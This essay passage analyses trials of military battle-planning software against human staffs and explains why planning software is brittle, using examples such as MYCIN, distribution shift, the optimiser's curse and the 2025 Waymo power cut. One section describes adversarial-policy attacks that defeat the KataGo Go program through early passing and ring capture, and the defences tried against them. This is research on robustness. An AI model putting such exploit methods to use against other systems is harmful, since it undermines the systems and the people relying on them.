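DARPA, the defence research agency that had observed overloaded teams in simulated battles, later tested software against live opponents. Its RAID program (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) predicted an enemy's movements during urban combat and recommended responses. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005.

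In each simulated battle, which lasted about two hours, a commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles on a mission such as defending a group of buildings or rescuing a downed aircrew. Five experienced players controlled 20 enemy teams and could use any tactics they liked. In half the battles, the commander had a staff of four experts, two in operations and two in intelligence, who predicted what the enemy would do over the next half-hour. In the other half, RAID made the predictions.

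Ownby and Kott matched the games in pairs, with the same commander, mission and starting positions in both. The two games were several days apart, and sometimes the staff went first and sometimes RAID did, which limited the effect of practice. The enemy players did not know whether they were facing the software or the staff, and said afterwards that they could not tell. A formula scored each game on progress towards the objective, enemy killed and losses avoided, with weights that depended on the type of mission.

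Commanders scored higher with RAID than with the staff in 11 of the 18 pairs. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, they averaged 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff.

Ownby and Kott give the statistical significance of this lead as 81 per cent, below the 95 per cent that researchers normally look for. If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would still finish at least this far ahead by chance about one time in five. The paper's standard deviation of 10 points leads to roughly the same figure, if it describes the differences within the nine pairs. The standard error of the average difference is then 10/√9, or 3.3 points, slightly more than the lead of 3.2, and a standard test for small samples gives about 82 per cent.

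The count of wins is no stronger. If each pair were a coin toss, the probability of RAID winning 11 or more out of 18 would be

[C(18, 11) + C(18, 12) + … + C(18, 18)]/2^18 = 63,004/262,144 = 0.24.

RAID would have needed 13 wins to bring this below the usual limit of 0.05.

But DARPA had only aimed for a commander with RAID to score as high as one with a larger staff. On the same assumption about the standard deviation, the 95 per cent interval runs from RAID scoring 4.5 points lower to 11 points higher, so RAID is unlikely to have been much worse than four experts. That alone would be valuable, because a commander at this level does not normally have a staff to help during a battle.

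The predictions are better evidence that the software had an advantage. On average, the staff's errors in predicting where enemy teams would go were twice as large as RAID's. RAID also identified demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. The two were about equally good at detecting feints, with RAID detecting four of the enemy's nine and the staff three. There were twenty enemy teams, far more than anyone can hold in mind at once. The staff and players said afterwards that RAID kept track of every team, while a single dramatic event could distract a person.

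The experiments suited this strength. Both sides knew the position, strength and movement of every unit, so neither had to recognise missing or false reports. Ownby and Kott did this partly to make the task manageable for immature software, and they planned to cut each side's initial information to about a quarter in the next phase. The 2005 results are therefore little evidence of how RAID would have done when its picture of the battle was wrong.

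The organisers also stopped the battle every 15 minutes to give the commander new predictions. RAID took two minutes on average to calculate one, and sometimes as long as five. In a real fight the enemy would have kept moving while RAID calculated or the staff conferred, so the pauses hid the harm that delay would have done to both methods.

Commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the scores measure the quality of the advice, not how commanders would have used it. The researchers also discarded a few pairs of games because the comparison had been contaminated. Each exclusion may have been justified, but the sample was so small that a few exclusions could affect the result. If they discarded three pairs and the staff had won all three, counting those pairs would make RAID's record 11 out of 21.

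### DASH-1 and the effect of practice

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, software companies build tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The first three events each covered one step in a longer chain of decisions.

The first test, in April 2025, was about deciding which actions, such as an attack, a rescue or a delivery of supplies, are possible, permitted and desirable when something appears on the battlefield. According to an Air Force press release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), crews using the tools took on average a seventh of the time to decide that they took without them. The software also produced three times as many valid answers,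 with an error rate similar to people's.

Crews always did the run without tools first. The second scenario was similar to the first, so they may have been faster with the tools partly because they had practised. Explaining their work to the developers during the event could also have clarified it for them. The organisers could not reverse the order, because the tools did not exist when the event began, but they could have asked half the crews to do the second scenario without tools and compared the two halves.

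### DASH-2 and the number of options

In July 2025, six companies and a team of military programmers took part in a test of choosing a weapon for a given target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software had produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in about 16 minutes.

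By those figures the software was 120 times as fast and produced about three times as many options. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, said instead that the machines were 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many solutions. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the process had taken his crew about ten minutes without the tools, not 16.

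These figures may all be correct if they measure different things. Claude may have been describing one problem and Ohlund an average, or one of them may have included the time a person took to read the software's answers. Unless we know what each figure measures, we cannot combine them into a single estimate of the gain.

Some of the software's options would not have worked. Claude gave the example of a recommendation to use an infrared weapon, which has to detect a target's heat, in cloudy weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes overall accuracy as "on par with human performance". It adds that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. This predicted improvement is for problems the developers had already seen, and the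 corrected program might do less well on new ones.

Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes to get through the options for one target, longer than Claude's crew took to plan by hand. A person will read only the first few, so the value of the rest depends on how well the software ranks them. The tools did rank their options, but if the first one fails to allow for cloud, the battle manager has to notice, and people under pressure often accept a machine's advice without checking it, a tendency called automation bias.

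### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

In September 2025 the task was to produce complete courses of action for problems ranging from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. People from the US, Canadian and British forces took part, and six companies and a military team supplied the software.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the people's. The tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. No other military trial described here found such a large difference in quality. Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

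Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. Participants had an hour to solve them, using unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes a mixture of junior and senior people who rotated through the experiment. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

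The organisers deliberately made the problems unfamiliar because the Air Force expects its battle managers to work with the other services in a future war. The trial is a reasonable test of that situation, but it doesn't show how the software would compare with an experienced crew doing its normal work, where people could rely on the kind of recognition that fire officers use.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered what they had read. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. If many of the human errors came from misremembered figures, a better way to look up the figures might have prevented some of those errors without automated planning.

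The software also benefited from work that people had done before the timed test began. The company with the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its program. If this preparation took nine hours (an invented figure) and the tool saves 18 minutes on each plan, it has to produce 30 plans from the same data to make up that time. It could easily do so in a long campaign, but not in an emergency that brings new data in a new format.

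### Comparing the best with the typical

The 49-point gap is between the best tool, at 97 per cent, and people in general, at 48 per cent. In an invented example that fits the published figures, six tools score 97, 75, 60, 50, 40 and 26 per cent, and four human crews score 72, 55, 40 and 25. The average tool then scores 58 per cent and the average crew 48, a difference of ten points, and the best crew beats four of the six tools.

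A buyer needs only one tool, so it is reasonable to judge the software by the best of the six if the same tool would win again. But the winner of a trial has usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose 80 per cent of every tool's plans are viable in the long run, and each tool produces 30 plans in the trial. The best of the six will then score about 89 per cent on average by luck alone. This effect is related to the optimiser's curse, which the next section explains. The Air Force could correct for it by testing the winning tool again on new problems.

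Luck of this size could not by itself produce a 49-point gap unless the tools generated very few plans. Henley calls the results initial and gives percentages without the number of options. She also does not say who judged the options or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. The CADET grades suggest that knowing or guessing this could affect their judgments.

The share of viable options is also an incomplete measure of a planning team, since a commander carries out only one plan at a time. If a crew proposes three options, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, there is an 86 per cent chance (1 − 0.52³) that at least one is viable, though the crew still has to recognise which one. A count of viable options also treats a dull but workable plan as equal to an excellent one, whereas CADET's judges could give the dull plan a low grade.

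It is also unclear how well the tools handled weather, and clouds had been a problem in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. SIGNAL Media lists weather among the trial's key concerns, but Ohlund says in Henley's account that it "wasn't a primary focus". The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools could now allow for cloud.

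The public figures for DASH-3 quoted here come from an Air Force press release and interviews with Air Force officers, and the Air Force has an interest in a good result. The reports on CADET and RAID also came from people with a stake in the software, but they include enough detail about methods for a reader to recalculate the results and find the weak points. DASH-3 needs a technical report with similar detail.

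Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that someone can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, all 13 would take just over four hours, and cutting one to a minute would save 7 per cent of the total.

Despite these reservations, the best tool probably did better than most of the crews on these problems, since only very large errors in the comparison would reverse the result. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's answers as "about 80% solutions" that her crew could build on.

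### Joining the steps together

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three of the steps in a trial called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). One program identified the possible actions against a target, a second chose suitable weapons or other means, and a third built a full course of action around them. Different companies could supply the three programs, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

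Linking programs can save more time than speeding up one step, but errors can add up from one program to the next, as they do over the steps of a long plan. The linked programs can therefore perform poorly together even if each scores well on its own step.

Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports one participant's estimate of the benefit. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and with the tool it completed five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. But his team had also had a week's practice, and the developers had spent that week adapting the software to the crews' comments.

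Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled those of the previous trials. He gave no figure for how many of the plans were viable.

The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the scenarios included mid-battle changes to the rules of engagement and problems with no perfect answer. The rule changes could test whether software detects that its instructions are out of date, but the release gives no scores for people or software.

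Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, predicts in the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that people and machines together will outperform either alone. The headline figures from DASH-3 cannot be used to test this, because they compare people's options with the software's and include no score for plans the two produced together.

### Planning on the day of surgery

Hospitals face a similar problem when operations overrun and someone has to decide quickly which room should take the next patient and which staff should move. In a 2007 study, Franklin Dexter, Ann Willemsen-Dunlap and John Lee gave anaesthetists, nurses and housekeepers nine simulated situations of this kind. Every participant had an up-to-date schedule. The researchers randomly assigned participants to also see a display of what was happening in each room, a computer's recommendations, both or neither.

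Without the recommendations, participants did no better than chance at reducing overruns and making working hours predictable, and the display of current activity did not help. The recommendations did help, though some would have made patients less safe, and participants rightly ignored those.

The researchers assigned people at random, so practice cannot explain the difference here, though it might in DASH-1. Participants tended to choose whatever got the most work done in each room per hour, even when this led to overtime, so they seem to have been pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers scored rather than simply choosing badly.

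The same thing could happen in a military trial. Software will do well if the judges happen to score the goal its developers wrote into it. An officer who gives up some speed to keep a unit in reserve may lose points for a choice a commander would have approved.

### The trials side by side

The CADET and RAID trials found no clear difference in overall quality between software and staff. CADET's judges did not know who had written the plans, and RAID's predictions were tested against opponents who fought back. DASH-3 found a large difference, but it gave people unfamiliar problems and singled out the best tool.

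| Trial | Task and people | Software, or people using it | People without it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADET, by 2003 | Detailed brigade plans; five Army staffs, nine judges | Mean grade 4.2; about 0.4 person-hours | Mean grade 4.4; about 16 person-hours | Too few gradings to show equal quality; staff time estimated |
| RAID, 2005 | City battles; one commander with RAID or four experts | Higher score in 11 of 18 pairs; average 75.5 in the second experiment | Higher score in at most 7 of 18 pairs; average 72.3 | Lead could be chance; full information and regular pauses |
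| DASH-1, April 2025 | Possible actions; US and Canadian battle managers | Decisions in a seventh of the time; similar error rate | Baseline | Run without tools always came first |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choice of weapon; US battle managers | 10 options in about 8 seconds, some not viable | 3 options in about 16 minutes | Officers gave conflicting figures |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Full courses of action; US, Canadian and British personnel | 97% viable for the best tool; under 1 minute | 48% viable; about 19 minutes | Best tool against typical people; unfamiliar tasks; data prepared in advance |
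| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked steps; US Air Force and Space Force personnel | 5 or 6 tasks in about an hour | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | One participant's account; no published quality scores |
| Operating rooms, 2007 | Changes on the day of surgery; hospital staff | Better decisions with recommendations | No better than chance | Staff may have had a different goal; no test of software alone |

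## What is brittleness, and where does it come from?

Software can match a planning staff in a trial and still fail the first time something changes. Because brittleness is a sharp drop in performance after a small change, finding it takes at least two tests, one under the usual conditions and one after such a change. These invented figures show the share of patients that four dispatch systems reach in time:

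| System | Usual conditions | One road closed | Ten roads closed | One road closed, extra planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 60% | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| Slowly degrading | 95% | 93% | 75% | 93% |
| Short of capacity | 60% | 59% | 57% | 93% |
| Brittle | 95% | 45% | 40% | 45% |

The inaccurate system has a high error rate, but a closed road hardly affects it. The second system gets worse roughly in proportion to the number of closures, which gives its users some warning. The third does badly only because it runs out of time. The brittle system performs as well as any of the others on an ordinary day, but extra planning time does not help it after a closure because it spends that time searching the wrong map.

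Whether a change counts as small depends on how we measure it. Closing a bridge changes one line in a list of 10,000 roads but may double the driving time to half the city. People usually call a system brittle when it fails after a change that a competent person would handle easily.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, applied the word "brittle" to expert systems, programs meant to embody a specialist's knowledge. He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the problems their designers had planned for and usually failed to detect their own limitations. The second fault is especially dangerous under time pressure, because the user gets no warning.

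McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms and laboratory results, applied its rules and recommended antibiotics. According to McCarthy, when people used it as intended, it scored better than practising doctors and about as well as specialists.

Given a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before that. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, which doctors have to replace quickly. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms and drugs but did not represent illness or death, so it could not check whether the patient would live long enough for the drug to work.

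MYCIN failed more safely when a user entered a bacterium missing from its list. It displayed "unrecognized response", so the doctor at least knew to look elsewhere. The cholera advice looked like any other recommendation, so the doctor had no such warning.

McCarthy expected a doctor to notice that the diarrhoea also needed treatment. His draft *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) had already drawn the general conclusion that, until programs have some common sense, a person must judge whether a program is usable in a given situation. The cholera case illustrates the danger but does not show how large it is. An intestinal infection was also outside MYCIN's intended field, so its designers might not have considered the departure small.

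### Writing down common sense, or learning it

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to cure brittleness by giving a program the general knowledge that people use when their specialist knowledge runs out. That knowledge includes encyclopedia facts and facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as the fact that an object cannot be in two places at once. People also borrow ideas from distant subjects. For example, a doctor who has run out of treatments might think of the disease as an invading army and try to contain it.

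*Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper about the project, gives the example of a rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases. A program for diagnosing skin diseases could use this rule to reject a question about spots on a rusty car. Lenat and colleagues planned to build their collection of rules over about ten years. The company behind Cyc (2021) reported that the work had taken 35 years and produced tens of millions of rules. That total shows how much people take for granted, but it doesn't measure how well the system handles problems nobody foresaw.

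The computer scientist John Holland suggested a different solution in "Escaping Brittleness", a chapter published in 1986. His programs started with simple rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action" and learned which ones to rely on by strengthening those that led, directly or indirectly, to good results. They also made new rules by recombining parts of the strong ones.

In Holland's scheme, a broad rule can coexist with exceptions. A dispatch program might have a general rule to cross the river by the bridge and a specific rule to take the ring road when the police have closed the bridge. The specific rule would override the general one whenever it applied. But the program can strengthen the specific rule only after getting results from some closures, so it could still fail at the first closure.

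### Missing conditions

The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. For example, to drive over a bridge, an ambulance needs fuel and a driver, and the bridge must be open to traffic. It must also fit under any height barrier, the road must not be icy, and if the bridge is a drawbridge, no ship can be passing.

Each omission may seem harmless because it matters so rarely. Suppose the designers leave out 500 conditions, and each one independently fails on one trip in 10,000. The share of trips that run into at least one of them is

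1 − 0.9999^500 = 4.9 per cent.

Adding 100 of the missing conditions would reduce this only to 3.9 per cent, and the planner would then need 100 more facts before every trip. In DASH-2, software recommended an infrared weapon for use in cloudy weather, which may be a real case of a missing condition.

McCarthy and other researchers developed forms of logic that assume nothing unusual is stopping an action unless there is evidence that something is. A program that uses such logic doesn't have to check hundreds of conditions before every trip. If the police close a bridge, someone still has to enter that fact, and the program needs a rule that a closed bridge blocks the route.

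### Untracked consequences

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, which is that a program needs to work out what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. For a planner with 50 actions and 200 facts, spelling out the effect of every action on every fact would take 10,000 statements, nearly all of them recording no change. Sending a crew to the hospital, for example, does not change the colour of the fire station.

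STRIPS avoids most of this work by treating every unlisted fact as unchanged, which causes errors when a change has consequences that nobody listed. Suppose someone does tell the planner about the closed bridge. Its map is now correct and it sends crews by the ring road, but it still predicts a 9-minute drive because nobody updated the driving time. Diverted traffic has made the journey 20 minutes.

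The consequences can also reach the nearest hospital, which may have fewer staff to receive patients if nurses who live across the river arrive late. McCarthy's list of the knowledge that expert systems mostly lacked includes general facts about how events affect situations.

### Objectives that fit only ordinary days

A planner's goal may also differ slightly from what its users want, because designers often choose one that is easy to measure, such as average driving time. On most days, plans that reduce driving time also save patients, so nobody notices the difference.

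Suppose two crews are stationed on the far side of the river. Two people there report minor injuries, and the software sends both crews because they are closest. While the bridge is open, this does little harm, since another crew can cross in four minutes if someone there has a heart attack. After the bridge closes, the same decision leaves the far bank without an ambulance. A dispatcher would probably keep one crew free, but the software counts only current journey times, which a reserve crew does not shorten.

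More computing power would not solve this problem, and could make it worse if it were used to cut a few more seconds from the average by reducing the reserve. MYCIN's advice on cholera had the same problem, because it was designed to treat the bacterial infection and did not take the patient's survival into account.

### Distribution shift

Software that learns from data does not need anyone to list every condition, but its training cases may not resemble the ones it meets in use. This difference is called distribution shift. One form is a change in how common each type of case is. Suppose a program's estimates of driving time are wrong by 1 minute on dry roads and 10 minutes on ice. If ice affects 1 per cent of trips in the test data, the average error is

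0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 minutes.

In a week when 60 per cent of trips are on icy roads, the average rises to 6.4 minutes, even though the program is no worse on ice than before. The original average made it look reliable because so few test trips were on ice.

Another form of brittleness occurs when the same information starts to mean something different. An ambulance dispatch program trained only on records from when a bridge was open may learn that any patient within a kilometre of a crew is about three minutes away. After the bridge closes, a patient on the opposite bank may still be within a kilometre, but the drive takes 20 minutes. More old records would not correct the error, since the bridge was open in all of them.

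GPT-4's collapse on the disguised block problems was a similar failure, though the best newer models lose far less from such a change.

### The attacks on Go programs

A planner that fails in one situation out of a million may run for years without trouble, but an opponent who can find and create that situation will make the planner fail every time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in KataGo, the Go program that did well on the hard problems described earlier.

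Researchers trained an attacking program in games against fixed copies of KataGo, moving to stronger versions as the attacker improved. The attacker could enter any position into KataGo's neural network and see which moves the network favoured, but had no direct access to its internal settings. The attacker learned only from its own side of the games.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had been set to use. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played from its network alone, without searching ahead. After the researchers added a rule that prevented early passing, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

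They trained another attacker against this protected version, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training. The new attacker led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. Beginners can easily learn to defend against this. In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

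| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but they show that a lack of computing power was not the main problem. At 4,096 positions a move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, it would take more than an hour to choose each move on a good home computer.

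The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. One member of the team, a strong player, studied its games and learned to use the same trick without a computer's help. He won over 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. Although the trick was simple enough for a person to copy, nobody is known to have used it earlier, in the three years since KataGo's release.

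### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. A version released the following May won all 50 test games against the original attacker while searching only 32 positions a move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same version of KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move.

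Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions. According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, a new ring attack won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when that version searched 4,096 positions a move, and 27 per cent when it searched 65,536. The developer also added positions from this attack to the training. Another attacker then won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched 65,536 positions a move.

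The researchers also found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and later lost a large group as a result. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but was less effective against deeper searches.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended KataGo, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. The defence therefore gave some protection against attackers trained with little computing, provided KataGo had time to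 search.

The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might have made a large ring hard to track. The researchers trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of top professionals, but a ring attack still beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 positions a move.

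Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. These programs learn mainly by playing against themselves. If neither side can attack a ring, the program does not learn to defend one. The attack would then be a distribution shift that an opponent causes on purpose. The researchers did not test this explanation by training an equally strong program in another way.

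KataGo's training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, but it rates networks by their games against other KataGo networks, so a high rating does not show whether a new attacker could still beat these networks with a ring.

Extra training against an attack has had similar results outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Training reduced the attacks' success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, but also lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. The attacking program then found a new weak point in a different part of the input.

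### The optimiser's curse

A planner can run into the errors in its model without any opponent, simply by choosing the option that looks best. Suppose three plans are equally good, and the estimate for each is equally likely to make it look 2 minutes faster or 2 minutes slower than it is. The chance that at least one looks 2 minutes faster is 7/8, and the planner will choose that one. On average, the chosen plan is overrated by

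2 × 7/8 − 2 × 1/8 = 1.5 minutes.

The estimates are right on average, but the estimate for the chosen plan is too favourable. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It also inflated the score of the best of six equally good tools in the earlier DASH-3 example. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the everyday example of choosing a supermarket queue that turns out slower than it looked.

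Estimation errors often follow a bell curve. Let σ be their standard deviation, and let Φ(x) be the chance that one error is below xσ. The chance that all n independent errors are below xσ is then Φ(x)^n. If φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, the largest error averages mσ, where

m = ∫ x n Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx.

When all the options are equally good, the planner chooses the one with the largest error in its favour, so mσ is also the average amount by which the planner overrates its choice. This amount is 0.85σ for 3 options, 1.54σ for 10 and 3.24σ for 1,000.

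The curse also affects options that differ in quality. The chosen option's estimate is always at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and the best option's estimate is right on average. The chosen option's true value is never higher than the best option's. So, on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever errors can change the choice.

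In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give results for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options are σ apart, the planner picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54σ. When they are 3σ apart, it picks the best one 98 per cent of the time and overrates it by 0.07σ. The original article gave 0.22σ instead of 0.54σ because of a mistake in the simulation.

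### When do more options help?

A longer list raises the overrating, but it can also contain better options. Suppose the true times of the available plans follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The estimated times then have a variance of s² + σ², so the winner looks m√(s² + σ²) better than the average plan. On average, only s²/(s² + σ²) of that apparent advantage is real. The true advantage is therefore

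m s²/√(s² + σ²),

and the rest is overrating. With s set to 3 minutes, comparing more plans has these effects:

| Plans compared | Time really saved, σ = 1 minute | Overrating, σ = 1 minute | Time really saved, σ = 9 minutes | Overrating, σ = 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 13.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 27.7 |

With small errors, searching 1,000 plans instead of 10 saves almost five more minutes. With large errors, it saves only 1.6 more minutes, so the longer search is worthwhile only if it delays the crews by less than that. If all the plans are equally good, the longer search saves no time.

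The formula assumes independent errors of similar size. A longer search can do harm when a few plans contain a much larger error. Suppose one plan in a hundred uses the closed bridge and looks better than any plan that avoids it. A planner that compares 3 plans has a 3 per cent chance of finding and choosing such a plan. The chance rises to 10 per cent with 10 plans and 63 per cent with 100, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. A slow dispatcher who considers only three plans would probably never come across one that uses the bridge.

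A planner can correct for the curse by reducing each plan's apparent advantage in proportion to its uncertainty. In the example above, a plan that seems to save 10 minutes with σ = 1 should save about 9, because 9/(9 + 1) is 0.9. A plan that seems to save 20 minutes with σ = 9 should save only about 2, so the planner should now prefer the first plan. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a related method for experiments whose results are too favourable because of selection. But no such correction will account for the closed bridge if the planner treats the driving time as certain.

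### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in the road, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained the failure in a public statement a few days later. Its cars already had a rule to treat a junction with unpowered traffic lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that Saturday. But a car would sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

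An invented example shows how a precaution can cause such a failure. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and cars seldom wait. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

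Unlike MYCIN, the cars detected an unusual situation and requested help, but too few staff were free to answer. One dark junction is a small departure from normal conditions for one car, but a power cut puts many cars in that position at once. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its service, when it had fewer cars on the road.

The 7,000 crossings are evidence that the rule for dark traffic lights often worked. They do not give a failure rate, because the figure counts only successes and comes from Waymo. The company said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A proper test of that change would need to simulate a whole fleet losing its traffic lights at once, because one car at one dark junction would never create a queue.

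## Is brittleness a permanent limit, and are people less brittle?

Waymo can prepare its cars for the next power cut, but it cannot list every other event that might confuse them. A common argument goes from this fact to the conclusion that people should stay in charge wherever surprises are possible. It has five steps:

1. A planner chooses its actions by using a finite model of the world.
2. An open environment, such as a city, always contains relevant facts that the model omits.
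3. The planner cannot detect the omission.
4. People can detect it, and can then improvise.
5. So people should make the decisions in open environments.

The first step is true but barely distinguishes machines from people, who can hold only about four items in mind and so also rely on finite models. The other steps need evidence.

### Dreyfus and Woods

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no set of rules could supply common sense. His example in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998) was a computer that has to understand a conversation about birthday presents. Its programmers might add the rule that nobody wants two of the same thing, but that is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have their own exceptions, since a child may already have too many marbles.

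The programmers could add another rule for recognising when an exception applies, but the computer would then need a further rule for recognising when to use that one. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus called this "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts" (quoted in Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*). A frame is a stored description of a familiar kind of situation. As an early review in The New York Review of Books pointed out, Dreyfus was claiming that failure was inevitable, a much stronger claim than that progress had been slow.

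Salay, in *Why Dreyfus’ Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, argues that Dreyfus was too hasty in rejecting AI that relies on internal representations, and accepts that researchers have solved McCarthy and Hayes’s logical frame problem. The harder problem is relevance. A planner can have the right fact in its memory and still not use it. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the problem as explaining how a system can respond to whatever matters in its current context.

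David Woods, who studies how people run complex systems, is the main source for the claim about improvisation. He contrasts brittleness with "graceful extensibility", a system's ability to stretch when a surprise takes it past its usual limits. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) applies the idea to operators facing a new kind of failure. They have to work out what to do and change the system while it is running. If they succeed, the system copes with an event nobody designed it for.

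Woods's theory explains why an organisation needs spare capacity to adapt, but it also assumes that resources are always finite, so people can run out of that capacity just as machines can. Staff with no spare time cannot improvise, as Waymo found when the power cut produced more requests than its staff could answer.

### What learned systems know

Dreyfus's regress is a problem for a program that uses rules to select other rules. In a neural network, training instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers so that the response depends on the context, and nobody has to write down the exceptions.

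In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on pairs of sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. By 2019 several language models had scored above 90 per cent, but Vid Kocijan and colleagues, who reviewed the results, did not think this proved the models had common sense.

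Broad training makes some omissions much less likely. MYCIN had no rule about patients dying, but a language model trained on medical text will have been trained on many statements that people with cholera need fluids. But a planner cannot learn from past text that a bridge closed five minutes ago, so it still needs a sensor or a person to report the closure.

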